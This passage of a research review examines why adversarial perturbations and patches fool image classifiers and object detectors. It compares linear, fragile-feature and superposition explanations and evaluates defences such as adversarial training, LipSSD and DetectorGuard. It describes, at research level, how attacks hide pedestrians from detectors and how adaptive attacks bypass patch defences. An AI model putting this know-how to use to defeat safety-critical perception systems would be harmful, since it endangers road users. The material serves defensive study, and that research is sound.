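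"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly non-linear model that responds only to inputs close to a learned centre. It still misclassified 55% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the deep network. But RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that resisted the attack couldn't fit their training data well.

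The linear account could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, a direction that fools one should fool the others, often with the same wrong answer. When the deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they agreed on the wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with only 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that linearity doesn't explain every shared mistake.

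The main objection to the linear account comes from *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible images divides into regions and the output is exactly linear within each. If the linear account were literally true, a clean image and its attacked version would lie in the same region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that the output is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the linear account's basic assumption.

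That result rules out the literal version, but the number of regions crossed doesn't show how much the slope changes between them. A path with a hundred slight bends can still be nearly straight, so the weaker claim that the small effects mostly add up over the distances attackers use could still be true.

If a detector is nearly linear in this weaker sense, one gradient step should cause most of the damage that ten steps cause. Nguyen and colleagues tested TOG on Faster R-CNN and found this for the vanishing attack but not for the untargeted one. Perhaps an untargeted attack keeps causing new kinds of error as the image changes, while a vanishing attack keeps lowering the same scores.

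Patches fit the formula too, because a larger ε can make up for a smaller n. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 colour values, and changing them by 82 levels on average adds up to as much as changing all 1.2 million values in the street photograph by 2. But a change of 82 levels is much more likely to switch parts of the network on or off, so the linear approximation is least reliable for patches.

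### Fragile patterns that do predict the label

The linear account doesn't say what the network's weights respond to. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that they often respond to genuine patterns in the data that people can't see. A feature, in their terms, is any function f that assigns a number to an image. With a label y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if

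E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it remains so under the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

E stands for the average over the data. Suppose a faint texture has an average value of 0.2 in images with a person and −0.2 in images without one, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5. The texture is useful on ordinary images, but an attack can lower its average in images with a person to 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which wrongly indicates that no person is present. An outline of head and shoulders with average values of 0.8 and −0.8 would still average 0.3 in images with a person after the same shift. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so the network learns to use both features. Ilyas and colleagues call features like the texture non-robust.

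Their best-known experiment tests whether such features exist. They took each training image, say a dog, added a small perturbation that made a standard classifier answer with another class, say "cat", and labelled the image "cat". In one version they chose the new class at random, and in another they used a fixed rule, such as turning every dog into a cat. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled throughout. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The table shows accuracy on those photographs.

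| Training images | CIFAR-10 (%) | Subset of ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new network was never trained on a correctly labelled cat, so it must have learned to recognise cats from the perturbations. The fixed rule is the harder test because the network can then learn wrong answers from the visible shapes. A network that learned only to label dog shapes "cat" would misclassify every real dog.

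On this account, attacks can transfer because networks trained separately on similar data can learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a relabelled dataset made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from that dataset, the more often attacks designed for the ResNet-50 also fooled a normally trained network of that architecture.

### Perturbations that teach a network nothing

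Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other causes may exist. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, where networks scored 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. They then used Preetum Nakkiran's method to make perturbations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. Networks trained on those images scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about as well as guessing. Some perturbations, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs, therefore fool a network without containing anything useful about the class.

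To estimate how common these bugs are, they showed each clean image and its attacked version to four more networks, identical except for their random starting weights. They measured how much the networks' combined output changed and divided that by the typical difference in output between two ordinary images from the classes involved. A value near 1 means the other networks also respond as if the class had changed, while a value near 0 means their output hardly changes. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks with a value below 0.1.

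| Largest change, out of 255 | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3 | 27.8 | – |
| 3 | 39.6 | 16.2 | – |
| 5 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 42.8 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16 | – | – | 24.5 |
| 32 | – | – | 3.5 |

Sharpness-aware training looks for weights that still work after small changes, and adversarial training includes attacked images in the training data. Sharpness-aware training made bugs rarer, but the smallest perturbation that could manipulate features shared between networks stayed at about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training raised that minimum to about 0.051. Bugs and manipulable shared features therefore seem to be at least partly separate weaknesses.

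Many attacks on detectors allow changes of 8 levels, a size at which bugs had almost disappeared from the standard classifier. If detectors behave similarly, bugs explain few of those attacks. Bugs should be even rarer in printed patches, because a patch on a pedestrian's shirt has to keep working as the wearer moves. Crawford and colleagues tested similar changes by randomly flipping, cropping, rotating and recolouring attacked images. Ordinary attacks still produced the attacker's label 95% of the time, compared with 4% for the non-transferable ones.

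Their measure treats any perturbation that affects several networks as using a pattern in the data. But networks with the same architecture could also share a weakness in how they store information, and the measure would wrongly count that as a data feature.

### Are fragile patterns real features?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested non-robust features on networks that learn without labels. They built CIFAR-10 images containing mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them in four ways. One used labels, and the others learned by comparing altered copies of an image, filling in hidden parts or removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and measured its accuracy relative to the original images. The non-robust images gave only 31% of the original accuracy with the worst method, while images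 containing mainly robust features gave at least 79% with every method.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also found that attacks transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks with the same architecture and different training methods. This limits the theory more than it refutes it, because detectors learn from labelled boxes and can still use a shortcut that works only in labelled training. It also suggests that attacks should transfer less well between two detectors if one backbone learned from labels and the other by filling in hidden parts of images.

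It's also unclear whether the non-robust features that small perturbations exploit are as alien as they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A pedestrian detector might similarly rely on the edge of a shoe rather than a texture people can't see.

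For detectors, the theory predicts that models trained on the same photographs will share weaknesses. Transfer results support this only partly, since Xie and colleagues' perturbations hardly affected a Faster R-CNN with a different backbone. Ilyas and colleagues' finding that architectures differ in which patterns they learn could explain this result within the theory. That explanation still requires an account of how the network represents the patterns, and superposition is one candidate.

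### Features that share too few dimensions

A layer with 256 channels can store far more than 256 features if only a few are active at a time. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles to each other, so activating one feature makes others appear partly active. Attacks may exploit this interference.

Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores three features, A, B and C, in directions of 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The network reads a feature by projecting the activations onto that feature's direction. Each feature therefore adds half its strength to the readout of any feature 60 degrees away and subtracts half its strength from the readout of any feature 120 degrees away.

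| Features present | Readout of A | Readout of B | Readout of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A = 1, C = 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

When only A is present, the network correctly answers A. The attacker adds C at a strength of 0.6, which lowers A's readout by 0.3 and raises B's by 0.3. The network now answers B, although B is absent and A is still the strongest feature present. C's readout is only 0.1, so someone looking at the readouts would hardly notice what the attacker had added.

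Networks can suppress weak interference by subtracting a constant from each readout and setting negative results to zero. If the constant is 0.5, the clean image gives 0.5 for A and zero for B and C, so the interference disappears. But the attacked image gives 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, so the network still answers B. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that this kind of correction works as long as the total interference stays small. An attacker can raise the total by slightly activating many interfering features, and can do so again at each layer.

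### Testing superposition in toy models

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which they knew the true answer even after an attack. The input is a list of numbers divided into groups, one for each class, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. A small network compresses the list into fewer dimensions than there are classes and then has to name the class. If v_j is the direction that represents class j and W is the matrix that compresses the input, the best perturbation for turning class j into class k is proportional to

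Wᵀ(v_k − v_j)

Each input therefore changes in proportion to how much it interferes with the two classes. Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the perturbations found by projected gradient descent. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random perturbations.

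The match is less surprising than it looks because the network in this test is linear apart from its final step, and Wᵀ(v_k − v_j) is the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. A gradient-based attack should therefore find this direction, and the linear account would predict it too.

Removing superposition is a better test of its role. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it stored each class at right angles to the others, and 1,000 attempts at each attack strength produced no adversarial examples. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the true answer. The network was still linear, so linearity wasn't enough to make it vulnerable, at least in this task. In another test, they forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs.

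In the same task, how often attacks transferred between networks depended on how the inputs were correlated. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 18% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were coupled in pairs, 32% transferred. With global correlations, in which neighbouring classes tended to be active together, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement and 94% transferred. The proposed explanation is that a network keeps features apart if they often occur together, so correlations in the data restrict how it can arrange them. If one network's arrangement is a rotated copy of another's, the best attacks on the two are identical.

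Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition (storing more features than there are dimensions) makes a network more vulnerable to attack, and whether training against attacks reduces superposition. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the training data led the network to store more of them and generally made it more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped when the network stored features in opposite pairs. Training the network on attacked inputs made it store fewer features per dimension. Some networks trained this way were more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

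### From toy models to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, froze it, and inserted a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer has fewer than ten dimensions, the ten classes have to share them. The table shows the results for a perturbation budget of 0.01. "Still correct" is accuracy under attack as a share of clean accuracy.

| Dimensions | Clean accuracy (%) | Still correct (%) | Attacks that transfer (%) |
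|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 | 61.7 | 52.4 |
| 3 | 67 | 69.6 | 44.6 |
| 5 | 76 | 77.0 | 40.2 |
| 10 | 81 | 81.8 | 42.1 |

Narrowing the last layer made the network easier to attack, as the theory predicts, and attacks mostly transferred better. But at a larger perturbation budget of 0.05, the network with two dimensions kept 4.9% of its clean accuracy and the one with ten kept only 10.5%, even though ten dimensions are enough to represent every class without superposition. Much of the weakness must have another cause. It could be superposition in earlier layers, but the experiment changed only the last one.

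Superposition isn't necessary for vulnerability either. Stevinson and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers modulo 113. It learned to use sines and cosines, which it stored at right angles, yet small perturbations still fooled it by corrupting those values. The researchers used their knowledge of this method to build an attack by hand, without gradients. It needed a perturbation of size 0.22, compared with 0.17 for the gradient-based attack and 0.97 for changing a single input. This is close to the standard for a mechanistic explanation, because they used the proposed mechanism to produce new errors.

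Gorton and Lewis looked for superposition in versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that others had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders on its activations and used the reconstruction error as a proxy. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately the autoencoders reconstructed its activations with the same number of active features. Attacks also increased the number of active features, by a factor of 1.1 after the first layer and two to four after the third block.

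Both results fit the theory, but other explanations could also account for them. A classifier trained on attacked images may stop using fragile patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect. It would then have fewer features to store and be easier to reconstruct, even if the original weakness came from the patterns and not from interference between them. The other result compares the number of active features in attacked and clean images, so random noise of the same size might also raise that number. Gorton and Lewis say they can't isolate superposition's contribution because they have no way to control it in a real network.

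They also argue that superposition explains the relabelling experiment, because the perturbations would contain interfering combinations of useful features. If so, the experiment's success doesn't favour either theory. Both may describe the same weakness, in which the data supplies the patterns and the network stores them too close together.

### What a detector adds

A classifier gives one answer for the whole image, while a detector computes scores and box coordinates at thousands of locations. With 80 classes, YOLO26's dense head computes 672,000 class scores per image. To add a false box, an attacker needs to push only one of them above the threshold, but to erase the woman, the attacker has to lower every good candidate. Adding boxes should therefore be easier, and in Navaratnarajah and colleagues' tests, Square Attack did add false boxes far more often than it removed real ones. All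 three theories are compatible with this result, so it isn't evidence for one over the others.

Box coordinates behave differently from scores because no threshold applies to them. If the network is nearly linear, steadily increasing a perturbation should steadily move the edge of the box. Ilyas and colleagues defined useful features only for class labels, but the idea extends to coordinates. For example, a faint contrast beside a person's coat might predict where the person's box should end, and an attacker could shift that contrast to move the edge.

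Superposition matters for detectors because each cell has to store what an object is, whether there is one at all, and where its edges lie. If these features interfere, a perturbation aimed at one output should disturb the others. The displaced and broken boxes that Cao and colleagues found might be an example, but their own explanation, that looser boxes survive once the best ones are gone, also fits. Recording the coordinates of every candidate box before NMS would show whether the attack had moved the boxes.

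Pretraining complicates the prediction about transfer. When Stevinson and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 test with a transformer pretrained on millions of ImageNet photographs, the arrangement of the classes varied randomly between training runs. They attribute this to the transformer's nearly perfect accuracy, because it didn't regularly confuse any pair of classes. Many detectors also start from a pretrained backbone, but they make far more mistakes, so it's hard to say whether their class arrangements would agree between runs.

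### An experiment that could separate the theories

The relabelling experiment could be adapted to detectors. An experimenter would take photographs without people, add perturbations that make a detector report people at chosen places, and label those places "person". A new detector trained only on these images would never have seen a person. If it could still find real pedestrians, the perturbations must contain patterns that real pedestrians share. Failure to find them would be evidence against the fragile-pattern account for this kind of attack. Success would be harder to interpret, since Gorton and Lewis also expect it.

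To tell the theories apart, an experimenter needs to change one suspected cause at a time. One could train several versions of the same detector and measure the smallest perturbation that makes each one miss a pedestrian. The table shows roughly what each theory predicts.

| Change to the detector | Linearity | Fragile patterns | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the image resolution | Easier to attack | Little change | Little change |
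| Remove fragile patterns from the training images | Little change | Harder to attack | Little change |
| Label 80 classes instead of 10, with the same channels | Little change | Little change | Easier to attack |

For the first row, the budget per colour value would stay the same, so doubling the image's width and height would give the attacker four times as many values to change. The new images should be enlarged copies of the old ones, since real extra detail could add new fragile patterns.

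A method for the second row comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who rebuilt training images to keep only what an adversarially trained classifier responds to. Ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust network. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated this, their classifier kept 42.2% accuracy under changes of up to 3 levels and only 2.0% at 8 levels, where the adversarially trained one kept 61.6%. They found that fragile features had come back. An attack on the detector would need a small budget for any difference to show.

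The experiment in the last row would use the same photographs for every version and change only which objects have labels. "Person" would be one of the ten classes, so every version would learn to find pedestrians. As a control, one version would have 80 classes and proportionally more channels. If superposition is the cause, the extra channels should undo most of the added vulnerability. If the classes are the cause, perhaps because they give the attacker more wrong answers to aim for, the extra channels should make little difference.

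The change might be weaker than intended, because a detector with ten labelled classes could still store features for unlabelled traffic lights and handbags that help it find people. The experimenter should also measure how far the "person" direction overlaps with other directions in the layer that feeds the head, and train one version that keeps the "person" direction at right angles to those of the other classes. If superposition explains the attack, hiding the woman from that version should be harder. Activation patching could then show whether the features that overlap with "person" are the ones that lowered her score.

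Neither Stevinson and colleagues nor Gorton and Lewis tested detectors, so their results don't show which row would matter most. The answer may also differ between attacks. Stevinson and colleagues suspect that patches may be unable to activate the combinations of features that superposition makes vulnerable, because the attacker controls only one region. The experiment would therefore need to measure patches separately from perturbations spread over the whole image. If more classes made the woman easier to erase with a faint change across the whole image, but not with a patch on the pavement, the two attacks would probably work through different mechanisms.

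## Why explanations are rare, and what one would add to current defences

Several of the experiments proposed so far need little more than a graphics card and a detector with public weights, but nobody appears to have run them. Part of the reason is technical, since researchers would have to follow thousands of candidate boxes, and the detector's hard thresholds can hide a repair. Incentives probably matter too.

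### Cheap scores and missing code

A drop in mAP takes little time to measure. Nguyen and colleagues ran ten steps of the untargeted TOG attack on a single consumer graphics card, which took 3.9 seconds on Faster R-CNN and 0.85 seconds on YOLOv3. If those times are per image, as seems likely, attacking 5,000 COCO images on YOLOv3 takes about 70 minutes. The researcher can then list the result beside the scores of earlier attacks.

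There is no standard way to score an explanation of why an attack works. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues groups the usual metrics under attack strength, time, number of queries, distortion, transfer and the detector's robustness. None of these measures what changed inside the network. Of the five research directions the survey recommends, the closest to explanation is finding out which architectures, training methods and datasets make detectors more robust.

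So there is good evidence that scores take little effort to produce and that researchers rank attacks by them. It is plausible that this discourages people from looking for explanations, because someone could spend months on patching experiments and end up with nothing that fits in a results table. But this is an inference, since none of these papers includes authors' or reviewers' accounts of their choices.

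The software problems are better documented. The survey lists public code for 12 of its 23 attacks, but Nguyen and colleagues could compare only five. They left out the others because the code was outdated or lacked a clear description of the software and settings it needed, and contacting the authors didn't help. Two of the five, TOG and DPatch, ran on rewritten code.

They give these problems as a reason why few studies compare attacks. That is convincing, but the problems account less well for the shortage of explanations. To study how one attack works, a researcher needs only that attack and a detector it runs on, such as TOG and YOLOv3. Missing code would be a problem later, when the researcher tried to show that the same mechanism is behind other attacks.

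### The case for doing without an explanation

Perhaps researchers rarely explain attacks because defenders don't need them to. A company that puts detectors in cars wants them to find pedestrians. An explanation of how one perturbation made a detector miss one woman applies to one set of weights, which the company may soon replace. If a defence stops every perturbation of a certain kind, it no longer matters how each one worked, and researchers might have built a better defence in the time it took to explain them.

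Larger and more varied collections of attacks can also improve defences, even if no one explains why the attacks work. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, assembled 94,000 images containing 94 types of patch. They report that existing defences can use these images to improve average precision by 15.09% at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

Adversarial training, LipSSD and DetectorGuard show how far a defence can go even when its designers haven't traced how any particular attack works. How these defences were built is documented, but it is again an inference that such defences are the reason few people look for explanations.

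### Adversarial training and the conflict between tasks

Adversarial training attacks the detector throughout training and trains it on the attacked images. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, extended the method from classifiers to one-stage detectors. They had to deal with a problem classifiers don't have, because a detector's classification and box losses can conflict.

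Zhang and Wang found that the gradients of the classification and box losses differ in size and often in direction. Suppose brightening one pixel by one level raises the classification loss by 0.3 and lowers the box loss by 0.5. An attacker who wants to raise the sum of the losses will darken the pixel, which raises the sum by 0.2 but lowers the classification loss by 0.3, making classification easier. Training a detector on such images would expose it to fewer strong attacks on its class scores.

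The two tasks also share weaknesses. Zhang and Wang tested attacks that used a single gradient step and pixel changes of up to 8 levels. Attacking only the classification loss made the boxes fit worse, and attacking only the box loss lowered classification accuracy. Both effects were measured before NMS, so NMS can't have caused them. The likely cause is the shared backbone.

Their training method keeps the two attacks separate:

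min over θ of [ max over x′ in S_cls ∪ S_loc of L(x′; θ) ]

Here θ is the detector's weights and L is the total loss. S_cls contains the images within the budget that maximise the classification loss, and S_loc contains those that maximise the box loss. In practice, the algorithm starts from a random point within the budget and takes one signed gradient step to raise the classification loss. From the same point, it takes another to raise the box loss. It keeps whichever image has the higher total loss and updates the weights on it.

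Later work supports the finding about gradients. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) reports that attacking the total loss during training worked no better than attacking the classification loss alone. The method in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) caps each task's loss so neither can dominate the attack.

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, and it can greatly reduce accuracy. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) repeated Zhang and Wang's training on SSD, a one-stage detector, using PASCAL VOC. The mAP on clean images fell from 78.7 to 46.6. It fell only to 64.1 in a version without batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations. Under the vanishing form of TOG, which the training hadn't included, that version had an mAP of 33.1, compared with 0.9 for the ordinary SSD.

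Adversarial training seems to reduce a detector's accuracy on clean images partly because learning from attacked images conflicts with learning from clean ones. In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), further training on clean images raised the loss on attacked images in most cases, and training on attacked images raised the loss on clean ones.

The protection also depends on how closely the training attacks resemble the later ones. *AdROD* (2026) compares two adversarially trained detectors and attributes the noticeably worse performance of one to a mismatch between training and test in both object class and patch type.

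### Limiting how fast the output can change

LipSSD, the detector that Lébé and colleagues designed, doesn't need attacked images for training. Its design limits how much a change in the image can grow as it passes through the network. A network g has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if, for every image x and perturbation δ,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ K · ‖δ‖₂

If K is 1, a perturbation with an L2 size of 3 can move the output by at most 3. The limits of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that can each double a change could together enlarge it up to 1,024 times. If no layer can enlarge a change, the whole network can't either.

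A convolutional layer multiplies its input by a large matrix, and the matrix's largest singular value is the most the layer can stretch any change in that input. Lébé and colleagues keep all the singular values close to 1, so the layer can't enlarge perturbations and doesn't shrink the gradients that training depends on. They also replace the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with one that sorts the values within small groups.

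The limit doesn't cover the whole detector. One pooling layer can triple a change, and the part that computes the boxes has no constraint, because it's unclear whether constrained networks can predict coordinates well. The confidence threshold and NMS are also unchanged. So LipSSD provides no certificate, which would be a proof that the woman's box will survive a perturbation of a given size.

The table shows mAP on clean images and under the vanishing form of TOG, written as clean → attacked. SLipSSD is a version with a looser limit. LARD contains images of runways seen from simulated aircraft.

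| Dataset and L2 budget | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, 3 | 78.7 → 2.2 | 65.1 → 19.5 | 56.6 → 37.4 |
| KITTI, 1 | 79.8 → 32.7 | 80.0 → 76.3 | 76.8 → 75.9 |
| LARD, 1 | 95.1 → 16.0 | 95.4 → 24.4 | 94.8 → 47.7 |

LipSSD loses 22 points of clean accuracy on PASCAL VOC but at most 3 on the other two datasets. Lébé and colleagues suspect that robustness is harder to achieve on data like PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes. A constrained backbone also can't start from ordinary pretrained weights, which may account for some of the loss. Training takes about twice as long, but the trained detector runs at normal speed.

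The perturbations on KITTI were very small. Its images are 1,024 pixels on each side, so a budget of 1, spread evenly, changes each colour value by about a seventh of a level. On the smaller PASCAL VOC images, a budget of 3 allows about 1.5 levels. LipSSD still had a large advantage on KITTI at the larger budget of 3, where it kept an mAP of 64.9 and the ordinary SSD kept 1.6.

Adversarial training did better than SLipSSD, the looser version, at almost the same clean accuracy. On PASCAL VOC with a budget of 5, the adversarially trained SSD scored 33.1 under the vanishing attack and SLipSSD scored 7.3. Combining the two methods gave 34.7. The abstract of *LipSSD* reports that the combination gains up to 15 points on unseen attacks, but that figure comes from the mislabelling attack. The gains on the other three unseen attacks were 1.6 to 5.2 points, and the combination did slightly worse than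 adversarial training alone on the two attacks used in training.

### A proof against hiding patches

Of the three defences, only *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) comes with a proof. It leaves the ordinary detector unchanged and runs a second network beside it. The second network estimates only where objects are, and each of its features has a receptive field just 33 pixels wide. If it finds an object where the detector has returned no box, the system raises an alert. If the detector returns a box where the second network finds nothing, the system keeps the box, so the second network can miss many objects without lowering accuracy on clean images.

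The small receptive fields make the proof possible. A patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most a block of 8 by 8 cells in the second network's map, which has 48 by 48 cells for a square image. The network sets negative class scores to zero before adding up the scores over small windows of the map, so an attacker can't use a few very negative values to outweigh the rest. The most a patch can do to hide an object is reduce to zero the contributions of the cells it reaches.

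Someone checking a test image can try every possible patch position, set the affected contributions to zero each time, and see whether a large enough cluster of high scores remains inside the object's box. If one remains for every position, the system will either detect at least part of the object or raise an alert against any patch of that size, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

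Xiang and Mittal tested DetectorGuard with YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector. The table shows YOLOv4's average precision with and without the defence, the share of clean images that set off a false alert, and the share of objects for which the proof succeeds. They ran the proofs on 500 images from each dataset.

| | PASCAL VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 92.9 → 92.4 | 73.6 → 73.4 | 93.1 → 92.4 |
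| False alerts (%) | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Certified, patch far away (%) | 24.6 | 10.1 | 30.6 |
| Certified, patch nearby (%) | 18.6 | 6.5 | 10.9 |
| Certified, patch on the object (%) | 7.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Accuracy falls by less than one point, but the proof covers few objects. In KITTI's driving scenes, the proof fails for 98% of objects when the patch can lie on the object itself. Those objects may still be detected under attack, but there is no guarantee. Small objects are the hardest to certify. If the street photograph were reduced to the size used here, the woman at the kerb would cover about 5 by 13 cells, and one patch could affect 8 of the 13 rows across her full width.

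The guarantee has other limits. It covers only attacks that use a single patch to hide objects. An alert counts as a success for the defence, so an attacker could stop a car by setting off alerts. The check also requires a clean image and the object's true box, so on a live camera image nobody can tell whether the pedestrian ahead is one of the certified 2%.

DetectorGuard also complicates the case for doing without explanations, because its design relies on a partial explanation of why patches work. Xiang and Mittal chose small receptive fields because they knew that large ones let a small patch corrupt most of a network's features. Zhang and Wang's training method likewise depends on a finding about gradients. Both defences used some knowledge of what happens inside the network, though neither required a full account of how a particular attack erased a particular object.

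### Predicting which attacks will transfer

If an explanation identified the features that an attack disrupts, developers could check whether another detector relies on similar features before running the attack on it. They would then know which public detectors an attacker could use as substitutes for theirs. This would be useful only if the explanation predicted whether an attack transfers better than a simple rule does.

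Attacks transfer slightly better between detectors with the same type of backbone, but this obvious rule is weak, so an explanation could improve on it. The transfer experiments by Nguyen and colleagues included four detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone. On average, perturbations made on another ResNet-50 detector lowered the mAP of these four by 9.9%, and perturbations made on detectors with other backbones lowered it by 7.9%. For DETR, the backbone made almost no difference (7.8% and 7.9%).

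However, the attacks in that experiment leave little to predict. In a larger test, random noise of the same maximum size lowered the mAP of the four detectors by between 4.4% and 5.9%. A better trial would use attacks that transfer strongly to some detectors and barely to others. The researcher would rank the detectors by expected damage and publish the ranking before running the attacks.

Nobody seems to have done this for detectors. In toy networks, the way features share dimensions did account for how often attacks transferred. This is some evidence that the approach would help, but that benefit remains unproven in real detectors.

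### Repairing one part of the detector

Adversarial training changes all of a detector's weights and, in Zhang and Wang's version, adds two gradient calculations to every update. If an explanation traced the woman's disappearance to a dozen channels, developers might be able to retrain only the layers that produce them. This could be faster and might preserve more accuracy on unaltered images.

Results from LipSSD suggest that such a repair would have to be made in the backbone. Lébé and colleagues left the part that computes the boxes unconstrained, yet when they attacked the box loss on PASCAL VOC with a budget of 3, LipSSD still had an mAP of 33.2, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary SSD. They also varied a training setting that trades accuracy for robustness. Although they applied it only to the classification loss, it also changed the detector's robustness to the box attack. They suggest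 that the setting changes what the backbone learns.

If that's right, repairing only the final layers would leave much of the weakness in place. The backbone is a large part of most detectors, so repairing all of it would take nearly as much work as retraining the whole network. An explanation would be much more useful if it traced the weakness to a few channels within the backbone.

The closest attempt at such a narrow repair suppressed a single feature in a robot's control model and recovered, at best, less than a quarter of the lost performance. The benefit remains unproven for detectors. A fair test would repair the suspected part of the detector, keep the rest frozen, and compare the result with full adversarial training at the same clean accuracy. It would also need new attacks on the repaired detector, because the old perturbations were made for the old weights.

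### Weaknesses removed and weaknesses hidden

Defences can look better than they are. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 patch defences and found that adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, could substantially bypass them. Saha and colleagues found that blurring the image also failed when the attacker's training included the blur.

Researchers can also misjudge a defence by using the wrong measure. Many defences try to locate the patch, and their designers often report how accurately the defence finds it. Zheng and colleagues found that average precision on the attacked object was a more reliable measure of how well the defence worked.

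These discoveries required only a better attack, not an explanation. But when an adaptive attack fails, it's unclear whether the weakness is gone or the search failed to find it.

When a defence filters the image and leaves the detector's weights alone, activation patching could help show whether it has removed a weakness or only blocked one attack. The experimenter would first find the activations through which the original attack made the detector miss a woman in a photograph. Then, with the filter in place, the experimenter would write those values into a run on the clean photograph. If her box disappeared, the weakness would still be there, and the filter would only be preventing one set of pixels from reaching it. This test wouldn't work as well after retraining, since the same channel might have come to represent something else.

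A weakness that remains in the network isn't always dangerous. DetectorGuard's guarantee holds for certified objects even though the ordinary detector is as vulnerable as before. Whether a defence removes a weakness or only hides it matters most when the defence has no proof, because an attacker may find another way to reach the same activations. It's well established that such defences can fail, but no published experiment seems to have used an internal explanation to discover a hidden weakness in a detector.

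### Attacks that nobody has run

DetectorGuard's proof is the strongest argument for doing without explanations, because it covers every possible pattern within the patch, including ones nobody has thought of. An explanation of one attack applies only to attacks that use the same mechanism. To show that a detector is safe in general, a researcher would also have to show that no other mechanism exists, which would itself be a kind of proof.

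General knowledge about attacks may still help where no proof is available. Among the defences that Zheng and colleagues tested, those based on properties common to all patches held up relatively well against adaptive attacks. This is only modest evidence, because defences with complex or random components also held up relatively well, and those do not rely on an understanding of patches.

LipSSD offers a more specific hint. Lébé and colleagues made perturbations that caused detectors to report cars that weren't there. The perturbations that fooled the ordinary SSD had little visible structure, while those that fooled LipSSD were concentrated around car-like shapes. Perhaps an attacker has to draw something that resembles a car before LipSSD will report one. If that were true in general, it would apply to attacks nobody has tried, and successful attacks would be easier for people to notice.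 The evidence is a handful of pictures, and Lébé and colleagues say it doesn't establish anything about all possible perturbations.

An explanation could be most useful for the objects that DetectorGuard can't certify. If activation patching showed that many different adversarial patches hide pedestrians by disrupting the same few channels, developers could constrain those channels and then test the detector against new kinds of adversarial patch. So far, nobody has shown that such a shared mechanism exists.

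### Do explanations help attackers more?

BlackCAtt gives some support to this worry, because its sufficient pixel sets made attacks smaller and harder to see. Navaratnarajah and colleagues also suggest using BlackCAtt in adversarial training, to focus the training on those pixels and their surroundings. They leave this to future work, so the benefit to defenders has not yet been measured.

Internal explanations would probably help attackers less than pixel sets do. Finding one requires the detector's weights, and someone who has the weights can already use gradients to reduce many detectors to almost zero accuracy. The more serious risk is that explanations could help attackers predict which attacks will transfer between detectors. An attacker who knew which public detector relied on the same features as the one in a car could choose a better substitute and might succeed without querying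 the car's system.

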